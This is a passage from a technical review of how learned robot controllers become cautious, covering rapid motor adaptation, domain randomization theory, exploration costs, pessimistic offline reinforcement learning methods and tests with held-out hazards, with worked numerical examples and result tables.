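The third design separates estimating from acting. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced it for a four-legged robot in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation). They first trained a walking controller in simulation with access to the true payload, friction, motor strength and terrain height, which a small network compressed into eight numbers. They then trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. Its training data came from walks in which the controller used the module's own early, poor estimates, so the data also covered what happens when an estimate is wrong. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the controller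 acts a hundred times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation. The physical conditions changed about once a second on average and sometimes went slightly beyond the ranges used in training.

| Controller | Success | Share of episode before a fall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, no estimate | 62.4% | 0.80 | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% | 0.74 | 1.17 m |
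| RMA | 73.5% | 0.85 | 1.34 m |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% | 0.75 | 1.15 m |
| Receives the true values | 76.2% | 0.86 | 1.35 m |

RMA closed about 80% of the gap in success between the randomized controller and the one with the true values, and nearly all of the gap in distance. Estimating the physical quantities worked less well than making no estimate. Different combinations of quantities can have the same effect on the robot's movement, which makes them hard to separate. The eight-number summary does not need to separate them, because it only has to lead to the right action.

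Kumar and colleagues call the randomized controller "very conservative", but it performed worse than RMA, an adaptive controller, falling sooner and using slightly more torque. To show that it was cautious in the sense used here, they would also have needed to compare it with a controller trained only on the nominal robot.

Explicit estimates can work when there are fewer quantities to identify. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained a module to estimate a robot's joint limits and trunk mass from 0.4 seconds of movement. In simulation, the resulting controller performed nearly as well as one given the true values. On the real robot with a 5 kg payload, it succeeded in five of ten trials, while the same controller without adaptation succeeded in none. With one leg limited to 30% of its normal range, the controller succeeded eight times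 with adaptation and twice without. The controller without adaptation received a description of the standard robot, so it acted on false information. These trials therefore show the harm of a wrong estimate, but provide little evidence of how much performance a controller loses by hedging.

Li and colleagues also report that, under the payload, the robot lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground for longer. Identification can therefore make a controller more careful when conditions require it, and a controller that identifies its load need not walk this way when it carries nothing.

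### How close memory can come to full knowledge

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a randomized controller loses by not knowing the real system in advance. It defines this gap as the return of the best controller for the real system minus the randomized controller's return on that system. If the system runs for H steps and can earn at most 1 per step, the gap can't exceed H.

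Chen and colleagues consider an ideal randomized controller, which has memory and has been trained to the highest possible average return over the simulated systems. They prove three main results, all of which assume that the real system is among those simulated and that the controller can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, D.

- If there are finitely many systems, and every pair responds differently enough to at least one action, the gap grows no faster than (log H)³.
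- If some systems are nearly indistinguishable, the gap grows roughly as √H. Between 100 and 10,000 steps, the achievable reward grows a hundredfold but the bound only about tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks.
- For some sets of systems, every controller has a gap of at least the order of √H, so no cleverer training method could remove it.

The proof starts from a strategy of trying the actions that distinguish the systems, ruling out those that don't fit, and then acting optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this strategy loses at most C on any of M equally likely systems. The randomized controller has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss on any one system is at most M × C.

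A controller without memory can't carry out such a strategy. On the bend with moderately uncertain grip, it would keep earning about 0.16 less per bend on average than a driver who knew the grip, so the total gap would grow in proportion to H. The theorems therefore do not apply to the many randomized controllers that react only to the current state. For parameters drawn from a continuous range, Chen and colleagues also have to divide the main part of the bound by the probability that training draws a system close to the real one. A wider range lowers that probability and weakens the guarantee, even for a controller with perfect memory.

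### Wide ranges without the module

If memory removes the need to hedge, a controller trained without it should hedge. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues, 2024) tests another method, which applies random torques to the joints in training, but the work also produced an example of this. On the website with their videos, the researchers report training a controller for the same model of robot as Kumar and colleagues used, with RMA's ranges but without its adaptation module. The controller "converged to a conservative behaviour". One trained on narrower ranges could follow faster speed commands and moved more dynamically, while one trained with no randomization did not transfer to the real robot.

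This fits the explanation above, but the evidence is videos without speeds or failure rates. Campanaro and colleagues also did not train a version with the module, so their comparison shows the effect of the ranges but not how much speed the module would have restored. Their controllers for this robot normally received a short history of joint errors and velocities. If the conservative one did too, that history was not enough to prevent the problem.

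In a different test, on the real robot, Kumar and colleagues switched off the module of a finished RMA controller. The robot then mostly stayed upright but didn't move forward. With more than 8 kg on its back, it didn't move at all, though it rarely fell, while with the module on it carried 12 kg. The controller had been trained to use an estimate that it no longer received, which may explain why it looked extremely cautious. In simulation, the controller without its module fell earlier than the ordinary randomized controller.

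### A racing drone that gained nothing from extra inputs

Ferede and colleagues tried to give their racing drones the same advantage. They added the last one, two or three actions to the controller's input, or the last one, two or three states, either from consecutive steps or spaced 0.1 seconds apart. They also tried adding the drone's physical parameters, either exact or with errors of 10% or 20%. Each version had the same training as the original, and none clearly improved on the controller that received only the current state.

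The short histories might have contained too little information, since Li and colleagues found that their estimates kept improving up to a history of about 50 steps. But short histories can't explain why giving the controller the true parameters didn't help, because it then had nothing left to identify.

Either the parameters helped little with this task, or the controller did not learn to use them. The simulated results for individual drones favor the second explanation. On the 5-inch drone, the controller trained for that drone alone earned a reward of 99, while the shared controller for both drones earned 77. A controller that recognized the 5-inch drone and flew it accordingly could have made up much of that difference. Ferede and colleagues name training time, the tuning of the learning algorithm and how they represented the parameters as possible causes, but did not test these.

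The learning signal may also matter. Eschmann and colleagues trained a specialist for every quadrotor, then trained a recurrent network to imitate them, partly because a single network that learns many tasks by trial and error often gets worse at some of them. The modules of Kumar and Li also had correct answers to learn from, whereas Ferede and colleagues relied on reward alone. Reward can be enough, however. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single controller that learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to use long histories on many legged and wheeled robots. One could test whether the learning signal mattered for Ferede and colleagues' drones by training a specialist for each simulated drone and having a network with the true parameters imitate them all. If that network still flew no better than the shared controller, the parameters themselves would be the more likely problem.

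### The price of finding out

A controller can learn some dynamics during normal operation, but others require a deliberate test. Suppose the car on the bend now faces a series of bends with the same unknown grip, between 0.7 and 1.3, and learns only whether it held the road. At the cautious speed of 0.837 it always holds, so it learns nothing and never speeds up. It would learn more by taking one bend at speed 1. If a crash loses only the reward for that bend, the test is worth doing when there are at least six bends. If a crash ends the run, the cautious speed is best however many bends remain. A car that could measure its grip by braking on the straight would not need the test.

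Robots face the same choice when they handle objects. Aoyama and colleagues gave a robot arm a separate controller for exploration, which pokes a puck until the estimates of its properties are reliable enough, then hands over to the controller that strikes it. They measured how quickly success fell as the error in each estimate grew, and rewarded the exploring controller for estimating the important properties accurately. The arm explored for less than 1.2 seconds on average and succeeded in 90.1% of simulated trials. A real arm succeeded in eight of nine trials.

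Memory alone helped little in that task. Domain randomization scored 23.3% with a recurrent network and 35.4% with a history of observations, while RMA scored 31.0%. The first two learned to push the puck before striking it, but their reward came only after the strike, so it was hard to learn which pushes had been useful. RMA's controller learns the task with the true values already available, so it gains nothing by exploring, and the adaptation module gets data only from the movements that this controller makes.

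Even useful movements may not distinguish one property from another. A heavy robot with strong motors can accelerate the same way as a light one with weak motors. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) therefore designs movements that separate the effects of different parameters. These movements are meant for calibrating the simulator before training, when engineers can choose a safe place to perform them.

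Identification also takes time, and the controller may act on an outdated estimate in the meantime. When Kumar and colleagues' robot walked onto an oily sheet, its estimate changed only after its feet had begun to slip. The robot recovered and crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. At its top rewarded speed of 0.35 m/s, it covers less than 18 cm in half a second. A racing drone at 8 m/s covers 4 m in the same time, or about two gates on Ferede and colleagues' course. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a real quadrotor needed about one second to recover from a wind direction it had learned before, while a method that had to refit its model needed about five.

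A fast start is sometimes possible. When Eschmann and colleagues switched on their controller with an empty memory while a drone was moving at 4.5 m/s, it brought the drone under control. But the drone had room to drift, and a wall a meter away would have made the test much harder.

Outside the training range, the controller may quickly settle on a wrong estimate of the dynamics. Eschmann and colleagues trained on thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5 and tested a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12. The controller kept it stable, but with a large error in height. The error disappeared when they limited the drone's ratio to 5. Some of their real drones also bobbed up and down, which they reproduced in simulation by delaying the velocity measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suspect that the network misidentified these drones because it relies heavily on changes in velocity and was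 not trained with such delays.

*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) makes a similar criticism of RMA, whose estimates from history are prone to overfitting when the real dynamics lie far outside the training range. Checking the estimate for anything unusual may not reveal the error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that learned models can map unfamiliar situations onto internal states that look familiar, which makes a check on the predicted state alone overconfident. Its method therefore also measures the model's uncertainty about the predicted transition. Aoyama and colleagues' arm measured its uncertainty, but a real puck with an off-center weight still behaved differently from any in the simulator. Their method can't correct for physics that the simulator gets wrong at every parameter setting. Updating the controller with real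 data, as in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), can extend it beyond its training range.

### When caution should fade

The clearest measurements of caution shrinking as knowledge grows come from a racing car. In *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing*, Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues (2026) built a speed planner that starts with a low estimate of the usable grip at each point on the track. After every lap, it raises the estimate where the car was stable and lowers it where the car began to slide. Over ten laps, the lap time fell from 37.15 to 24.32 seconds, partly because the first lap began from a standstill. The ten laps averaged 26.90 seconds, against 29.30 for a planner with a fixed, cautious estimate. Most of the gain came from harder acceleration and braking, because the car was already cornering close to its limit.

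Engineers designed that planner by hand, so its initial caution was deliberate. The evidence for learned controllers is less direct. Kumar and colleagues showed that estimating the conditions improves performance, and Eschmann and colleagues showed that estimates improve during a flight, but neither group measured whether the controller started gently and then sped up.

It is still reasonable to infer that a controller should become less cautious as it learns the dynamics. If it is slow only because the machine might be weak, evidence that the machine is strong removes the reason to be slow. Caution with another cause should remain. A controller that has identified a slippery road, for example, still has to drive slowly on it.

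The inference fails when a mistake cannot be undone before the estimate settles. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the controller's first action is irreversible. It must choose one of M options without knowing which one leads to a reward, and the others lead to none. With ten options, it gets no reward nine times out of ten, and memory doesn't help because the information arrives too late. If one option were a safe fallback with a modest reward, a controller that stood to lose enough would keep choosing it, however good its memory.

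Caution can also persist because good conditions are rare. In another of their examples, a familiar action always earns 0.5 per step. A second action earns 1 per step in one system and less than 0.25 in all the others, which outnumber the steps in the run by more than four to one. Trying the second action once would reveal whether the controller is in the favorable system, but the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. The controller with the highest average reward across the systems therefore never tries it, and earns only half the achievable reward in the favorable system.

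To test whether a controller's caution comes from uncertainty about the dynamics, a designer can clear its memory during operation. If it does, the controller should slow down or widen its margins just after the reset, then return to its earlier behavior as its estimate settles. A second controller that receives the true parameters should show no such change. If both are equally slow throughout, the cause is more likely to be the reward, the machine's physical limits or poor training.

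## Learning from recorded data with pessimistic value estimates

A controller with memory can try an action, observe how the machine responds and adjust. An offline learner cannot check its value estimates this way during training, which is why many offline methods make those estimates pessimistic. Whether this pessimism makes the controller cautious depends largely on what the recorded data contains.

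### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, rewards vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the recordings contain each action once. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it overestimates the value of its choice by 1.54 on average. With 100 samples of each action, the average overestimate shrinks to 0.15.

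The learner chooses actions using the same data that produced its estimation errors, so it tends to choose actions whose values it happens to overestimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. Uneven data make the problem worse, since an action sampled once can appear better than a well-tested one just because its estimate is noisier.

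In a task with many steps, the error also spreads. Learners usually estimate an action's value as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so an overestimate for one state raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. A learner in a simulator would visit the overestimated state, earn less than expected and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't make that correction because it can't visit the state.

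Underestimating a controller's value does less harm than overestimating it. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a bound on how much a learner loses by choosing a controller using estimated values instead of true ones. The bound has two parts. The first is small if at least one good controller is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any controller, so a single badly overrated one can spoil the choice. They also argue that bad controllers vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so an overrated controller is probably a bad one.

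### Subtracting the uncertainty

The method that Jin and colleagues propose, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task and works backward. At step h it computes

Q(s, a) = B(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

where B(s, a) is the estimated reward for action a in state s plus the estimated value of the next state, and Γ(s, a) is the penalty. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, B is wrong by no more than Γ for every state and action. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the program also keeps Q between 0 and the number of steps left. It then picks the action with the highest Q and uses that Q as the state's value when it moves back one step.

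When the learner can count how often each action occurs, a natural penalty is c/√n, where n is the count and c sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Many online learners add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration, so Jin and colleagues only had to reverse its sign.

A controller trained on value estimates that are penalized for uncertainty provably falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the total penalty along the best controller's path. The data therefore need to cover good behavior well, but not all the bad alternatives. If the best path is missing from the recordings, its penalties are large and the guarantee is weak.

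The choice between two actions can depend on c. For example, action A might have an estimated value of 1.0 from 100 samples, and action B an estimated value of 1.3 from 4 samples.

| Penalty strength c | Value of A after penalty | Value of B after penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.925 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |

If B's true value is 1.3, a learner with c = 1 loses 0.3 every time it chooses A, or 300 over 1,000 uses. It never tries B, so nothing reveals the mistake. Three more samples of B with the same average would have reversed the choice. If B's true value is 0.7, the learner with c = 0.5 loses 0.3 each time it chooses B, but its operators would see the disappointing results.

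Action A has a small penalty because people chose it often. They may have done so for bad reasons, so the small penalty doesn't mean that A is safer.

### Three ways to penalize the unfamiliar

A robot's joint angles never repeat exactly, so practical methods cannot rely on counting and need another measure of unfamiliarity. MOPO, a method from 2020, trains several neural networks on the recordings to predict what the machine will do next. It then trains the controller on episodes simulated with these networks, lowering each reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the predictions. Prediction errors build up over time, so the simulated episodes start from recorded states and typically last only one to five steps.

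MOReL, from the same year, also trains several models but uses a threshold. When the models' predictions for an action disagree by more than a set amount, the imagined episode moves permanently to a state with a large penalty, so the controller learns to avoid going beyond the data. Because imagined episodes cannot continue into poorly known states, MOReL can run them for as long as 500 steps.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) needs no model of the dynamics. It trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions the network rates highly and pushes up the values of recorded actions. For a single state, the term is

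α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions],

where the sum runs over all actions and α sets the strength. In the two-action example, this pushes down an action if its share of the exponentials exceeds its share of the recordings. B's shares are 57% and 4%, so its value falls, while A's rises.

CQL's push depends on how often people chose B relative to A, not on how much is known about B. With 10,000 samples of A and 400 of B, the c/√n penalties would shrink to a tenth, but CQL's push at the same α would be as strong as before. Buckman and colleagues similarly criticize a related family of methods, which penalize any departure from the recorded behavior, because they may never find the best controller even with unlimited data.

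### Pessimism as planning for the worst model

All these penalties can be understood as worst-case training in which the recordings, rather than a designer's list of ranges, determine the possible models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the set of all models of the machine that are consistent with the data. A pessimistic learner prepares for the least favorable model in that set.

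In the two-action example with c = 1, the plausible values run from 0.9 to 1.1 for A and from 0.8 to 1.8 for B. Comparing the lower ends gives the same choice as subtracting the penalties.

Some methods consider only recorded actions when they estimate the value of the next state. Ni and colleagues prove that this amounts to planning against an extreme set of models. Each model matches the data for recorded actions, but any unrecorded action leads to a trap that the machine can never leave, where rewards may be as low as the scale allows. If the lowest reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an unrecorded action has a value of −100, and no controller would choose it if a recorded action were available.

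A penalty such as MOPO's is a milder version. The adversary may now change the model, but it pays a charge that grows with the size of the change, much as the adversary of the one-dimensional machine paid for each push. For one standard measure of change, the adversary's best response lowers an action's value by approximately

γ × (variance of the next state's value) / (2α),

where γ is the discount factor and α is now the rate of the charge. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, the variance is 25, and with α = 50 and γ close to 1 the penalty is about 0.25. In practice, the variance comes from several learned models, so it mixes real randomness in the machine with ignorance about it. More data can reduce only the ignorance.

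In robust adversarial training, the designer usually set the adversary's limits. Here the limits depend on the recorded data, so the adversary has little freedom where data are plentiful and a great deal where they are scarce.

### Training on the wrong reward

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) provides striking evidence that pessimism alone can produce careful behavior. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who estimated a walking robot's trunk mass.) The researchers made three versions of standard recordings of simulated robots, replacing each reward with zero in the first, a random number between 0 and 1 in the second, and the negative of the true reward in the third, so that falling over quickly would seem desirable.

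They trained about 16,000 controllers with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts which action would lead to a requested return and is not pessimistic. The recordings included 15 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, for a hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah, and 15 sets of robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

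As in Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiment, the hopper's true reward is mainly for staying up and moving forward. The table gives ATAC's scores on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Source of the recordings | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.2 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
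| Half-trained controller | 44.3 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Everything seen while training it | 15.0 | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-trained and expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

Except in the third row, controllers trained on wrong rewards did about as well as those trained on the true one. For a fair comparison, every controller in the last four columns trained on recordings without the final step of each fall. Li and colleagues' main comparison kept those steps when training on the true reward, which lowered the true reward's score on the random recordings to 5.6 and made the wrong rewards look better than they are.

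The controllers also stayed up much longer than the recorded hoppers. In the recordings of random actions, the hopper fell after 22 steps on average. A controller trained on these recordings with reversed rewards stayed up for 959 of a possible 1,000 steps.

On the recordings of the half-trained controller, training with the three wrong rewards led to episodes of nearly 1,000 steps, against 840 with the true reward. Converted back into points, the scores are about 3.0 per step for the wrong rewards and 3.4 for the true one. One of those points is for staying up, so the hoppers moved at roughly 2.0 and 2.4 m/s. Slower hopping with fewer falls looks like caution, and these controllers learned it from rewards that did nothing to discourage falling. This is not a matched comparison in the earlier sense, because it changed the reward rather than the source of uncertainty.

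The third row shows a less useful kind of caution. With PSPI and reversed rewards, the hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0, which converts to about 989 points, almost exactly what it would earn by standing still. With the true reward, the PSPI hopper also stayed up for all 1,000 steps while moving at about 2.2 m/s, so standing still gave up all of that speed and prevented no falls. These recordings came from many stages of training and contained several ways to stay up, so staying up was not enough to lead the learner to a good gait.

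The half-cheetah doesn't fall, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality. On the mixture of half-trained and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41 to 46 with the wrong ones, below imitation's 67.9.

On the walker's half-trained recordings, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. Most of this drop may come from removing the falls from the data, since CQL scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed. Li and colleagues suspect that removing them makes its value estimates unstable.

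In the robot-arm tasks, success ended the episode, while failed episodes ran to a limit of 500 steps. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the reversed reward, against 58% for imitation. It did worse than imitation at opening a drawer, succeeding in 35% of trials with zero reward and 72% with the true reward, against 88% for imitation. The researchers had added the signal that ends an episode on success. Without it, all the recordings would have had the same length, and there would generally have been no such bias to exploit.

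All these scores depend on tuning. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score, so the true reward influenced the result even when the learner never saw it. Someone without the true reward could not have chosen settings this way. For ATAC on the recordings of random actions, for example, the best strength setting was 100 with zero reward and 1 with reversed reward.

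### How staying in the data becomes a constraint

A small grid world shows the mechanism. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Each recording stopped if the agent touched the lava and otherwise ran to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

Li and colleagues found that imitation failed on these recordings, but pessimistic value iteration learned the same route to the key with each of the three wrong rewards. The reason is easiest to see with zero rewards. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, and the learner assumes a reward of −1 for every step it has no data about. The recordings end at the lava, so a route that enters it at step 5 has a value of −15. The learner prefers the route to the key, which has a value of 0.

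An imitation learner chooses actions that appear in the data, even when they lead to states the data doesn't cover. A pessimistic learner works backward from those states and avoids actions that would take it there.

Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Let c(s, a) be 0 if the data contain action a in state s, and 1 if they don't. With enough pessimism, the learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

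maximize the return from the recorded rewards, subject to the expected total of c being zero.

It looks for the best controller among those that do only what the data covers. The proof assumes the data includes everything the best controller would do, so that at least one good controller satisfies this constraint.

A pessimistic learner has to do well under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards and stays above some very low limit elsewhere. One such function subtracts a large penalty λ at every step outside the data. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total recorded rewards of two controllers can differ by at most 200. With λ = 10,000, a controller that is close to the best can spend no more than about 200/10,000 = 0.02 discounted steps outside the data. Reversing the recorded rewards changes which controller is best inside the data, but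 it can't make leaving the data worthwhile.

The proof covers ATAC, PSPI, MOPO, MOReL and several other methods. It doesn't cover CQL, IQL or the decision transformer.

### Familiar is not the same as safe

Constraining a controller to stay within the data leads to good behavior only if staying there requires it. Li and colleagues say that data has a positive bias if every controller that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Expert recordings have this bias because a controller can stay within them only by following the expert. Recordings that stop at a failure often have it too.

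The same algorithm can learn to fall if the recordings include falls, because a fallen hopper can stay on the ground indefinitely without leaving the states covered by the data. Li and colleagues therefore removed the falls before training on wrong rewards. Someone had to decide what counted as a failure, so the information about danger came from editing the data rather than from the reward.

More pessimism cannot correct bad habits in the recordings. If the recorded drivers follow too closely and have been lucky, a stronger penalty makes the controller keep to that habit more strictly.

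Deleting failures can also mislead the learner when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose ten recorded cars take an icy bend at the same speed and one slides off. If an engineer deletes the step in which it slides, the other nine remain as evidence that the speed is fine. Keeping the accident and labeling it would be better here, even though the engineer would then have to write an explicit penalty.

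Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe controller can stay within the data, then the learned controller visits only safe states with high probability. They test this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets from the SafetyGymnasium benchmark by deleting every step with a safety cost and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest without further changes.

ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safe-learning method for each dataset, which trained on all the data and was given the limit, did so on 7. That is a good result for such simple filtering, but the failures were large. In the four tasks that involve driving in circles, the two methods' costs were 2.4 to 6 times the limit, even though filtering had removed every costly step from their training data. The limit also allowed a total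 cost of up to about 34 per episode, so even the successes included violations.

### When strong pessimism rules out good behavior

The more a learner distrusts unfamiliar actions, the more good ones it rejects. Buckman and colleagues describe this with a strength α between 0 and 1. If U is the uncertainty about a given good controller and Umax is the largest uncertainty about any controller, the learner's loss is at most that controller's own shortfall plus

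(1 + α) U + (1 − α) Umax.

With U = 0.2 and Umax = 5, the uncertain part falls from 5.2 without pessimism to 0.4 with full pessimism. This bound alone always favors full pessimism, because U cannot exceed Umax. But it describes only the worst case, and Buckman and colleagues say that the best level of pessimism in general lies between the extremes.

Methods that penalize departures from recorded behavior reach an extreme at a much smaller α. In one version that Buckman and colleagues analyze, the learner simply imitates the recordings, including the operators' mistakes, once α reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. Penalizing uncertainty instead avoids some of these mistakes. When a few expert recordings are mixed with many random ones, imitation gets worse, but a learner that penalizes uncertainty can still follow the expert.

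A designer can avoid a fixed penalty by estimating the probable value of an unfamiliar action. Suppose the rewards in the two-action example have a standard deviation of 1, and the designer expects action values of about 0.5, give or take 0.5. Combining that expectation with the data gives 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B, so the learner picks A without a penalty. If the designer expects values of about 1.0 instead, the estimates are 1.00 and 1.15, and the learner picks B. The caution comes from a belief about the usual value of untried actions, which the designer can check against other machines.

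### Planning for the average model instead

In work that first appeared in December 2025, Ni and colleagues apply this Bayesian approach to whole controllers. They replace the worst model with an average over all plausible ones, as in domain randomization, except that the recordings determine the distribution of the dynamics. The controller also has memory, so it can identify which model fits as it runs.

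The first example has two actions and 100 rounds. The recordings contain only the first action, which gives a point half of the time. A learner with a strong enough penalty always chooses that action. The Bayesian controller tries the second one briefly and then settles on the better of the two. If the second action gives a point 90% of the time, never trying it loses 40 points on average. If it gives a point 10% of the time, trying it ten times loses only 4 on average. The comparison would be very different if a bad outcome destroyed the machine.

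Without a penalty, overrated actions become a problem again. The algorithm, NEUBAY, addresses this by simulating much longer episodes. The estimated value of an action is the sum of the simulated rewards over H steps plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. Most of the overestimation comes from that final-state estimate. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200.

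Long imagined episodes are useful only if the models stay accurate, so Ni and colleagues train 100 models and use a single one throughout each episode. They also normalize the signals inside each network, which keeps its predictions from growing without limit. An episode stops early when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Episodes commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps, compared with 1 to 20 in most earlier work. With a stricter threshold, which 10% of recorded steps exceed, the average score on the 12 main D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

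NEUBAY doesn't penalize unfamiliar situations, but that stopping rule still limits how much training relies on its models there. Real recordings also make up a large share of its training data in many tasks, which Ni and colleagues describe as a softened form of regularization.

On average, NEUBAY came close to the best pessimistic methods on one of four groups of tasks and trailed on the others.

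| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY only with methods that learn a model. It set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did best where the recorded behavior was poor or moderately varied, ranking among the best methods on 10 of those 18 datasets, compared with only 3 of the 15 where the behavior was decent and narrow. On recordings of the walker acting randomly, it scored 34.1 against a previous best of 27.9. On recordings of a half-trained hopper, it scored 54.2, about half of the best method's 110.8.

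Ni and colleagues also modified NEUBAY to penalize disagreement between the models, keeping the rest of the design the same. The averages for the hand and the maze leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Penalty strength | D4RL | NeoRL | Robot hand | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
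| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the average score everywhere, but results differed greatly between datasets. With a suitable penalty, the score on recordings from a half-trained hopper controller rose from 54.2 to 105.8. Other datasets that benefited needed different penalty strengths, so a designer cannot choose one value in advance.

The strength of pessimism is hard to choose because comparing strengths requires trials on the real machine, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings of NEUBAY for each dataset by running controllers in the test environment, and this is common for pessimistic methods too. The scores for NEUBAY and the pessimistic methods are therefore better than a designer could expect without such trials. If some trials are possible, a designer can start with strong pessimism and relax it during online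 training.

The comparison of penalty strengths is nearly the matched experiment needed to detect caution, since only the penalty changes. But the results are given as returns, and a higher return on the hopper could come from fewer falls, faster hopping or both. Recording speed and falls separately at each penalty strength would show which. Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalties back for safety-critical machines.

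## Testing whether the caution extends to new hazards

A robot trained on uncertain mass and friction may have learned to move carefully in general, or only to cope with heavy loads and slippery floors. The difference matters when the robot meets something nobody simulated, such as a gust of wind or a loose foot. Xie and colleagues' results with weakened designs are discouraging, because randomization made those designs less able to withstand sideways pushes and slopes, which their training had not varied.

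### Holding hazards out of training

To extend the matched comparison described earlier to new hazards, the designer only has to set aside a few hazards before training, never vary them during training, and then expose both controllers to them. The held-out hazards have to be physically different from the varied ones, so extra payload is a poor choice if training varied the mass. They should also be hard enough that the controller trained without uncertainty fails fairly often, because otherwise the other controller has little room to do better.

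A useful third controller is the one trained without uncertainty, with its speed capped to match the cautious one's. If it fails as rarely as the cautious controller, the protection came from going slowly, and a speed limit would have provided it more simply.

Average reward can hide dangerous failures, the most important result in a test of caution, because a robot that stops short of its goal may receive as little reward as one that falls down the stairs. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted dangerous and acceptable failures separately. Their learner had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without touching lava, and running out of time was an acceptable failure. On new maps, a standard learner still walked into lava after training on 1,000 maps. Averaging nine networks made this rarer, as did a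 separate classifier that blocked dangerous moves, but with more than 100 training maps the classifier also reduced the number of maps solved. The training maps also contained lava, so the experiment tested new layouts rather than new hazards.

Travel times need similar care. *SAFTER* (2026), which tests safety filters for navigation among unfamiliar obstacles, reports them only for successful runs and warns that they must be read together with success rates. Otherwise, a controller that fails on every difficult course can look fast because only its runs on easier courses count.

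The size of the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar conditions can also mislead. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, with an explicit limit on risk. Each controller trained on one patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. For seven algorithms, the share of time with blood sugar in the healthy range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%. The eighth improved from 37% to 39%, so it would rank first by size of drop even though it was by far the worst controller. The experiment shows that a safety limit learned on one simulated patient doesn't fully carry over to others. It didn't test whether randomization would have helped, because no controller was trained on many varied patients.

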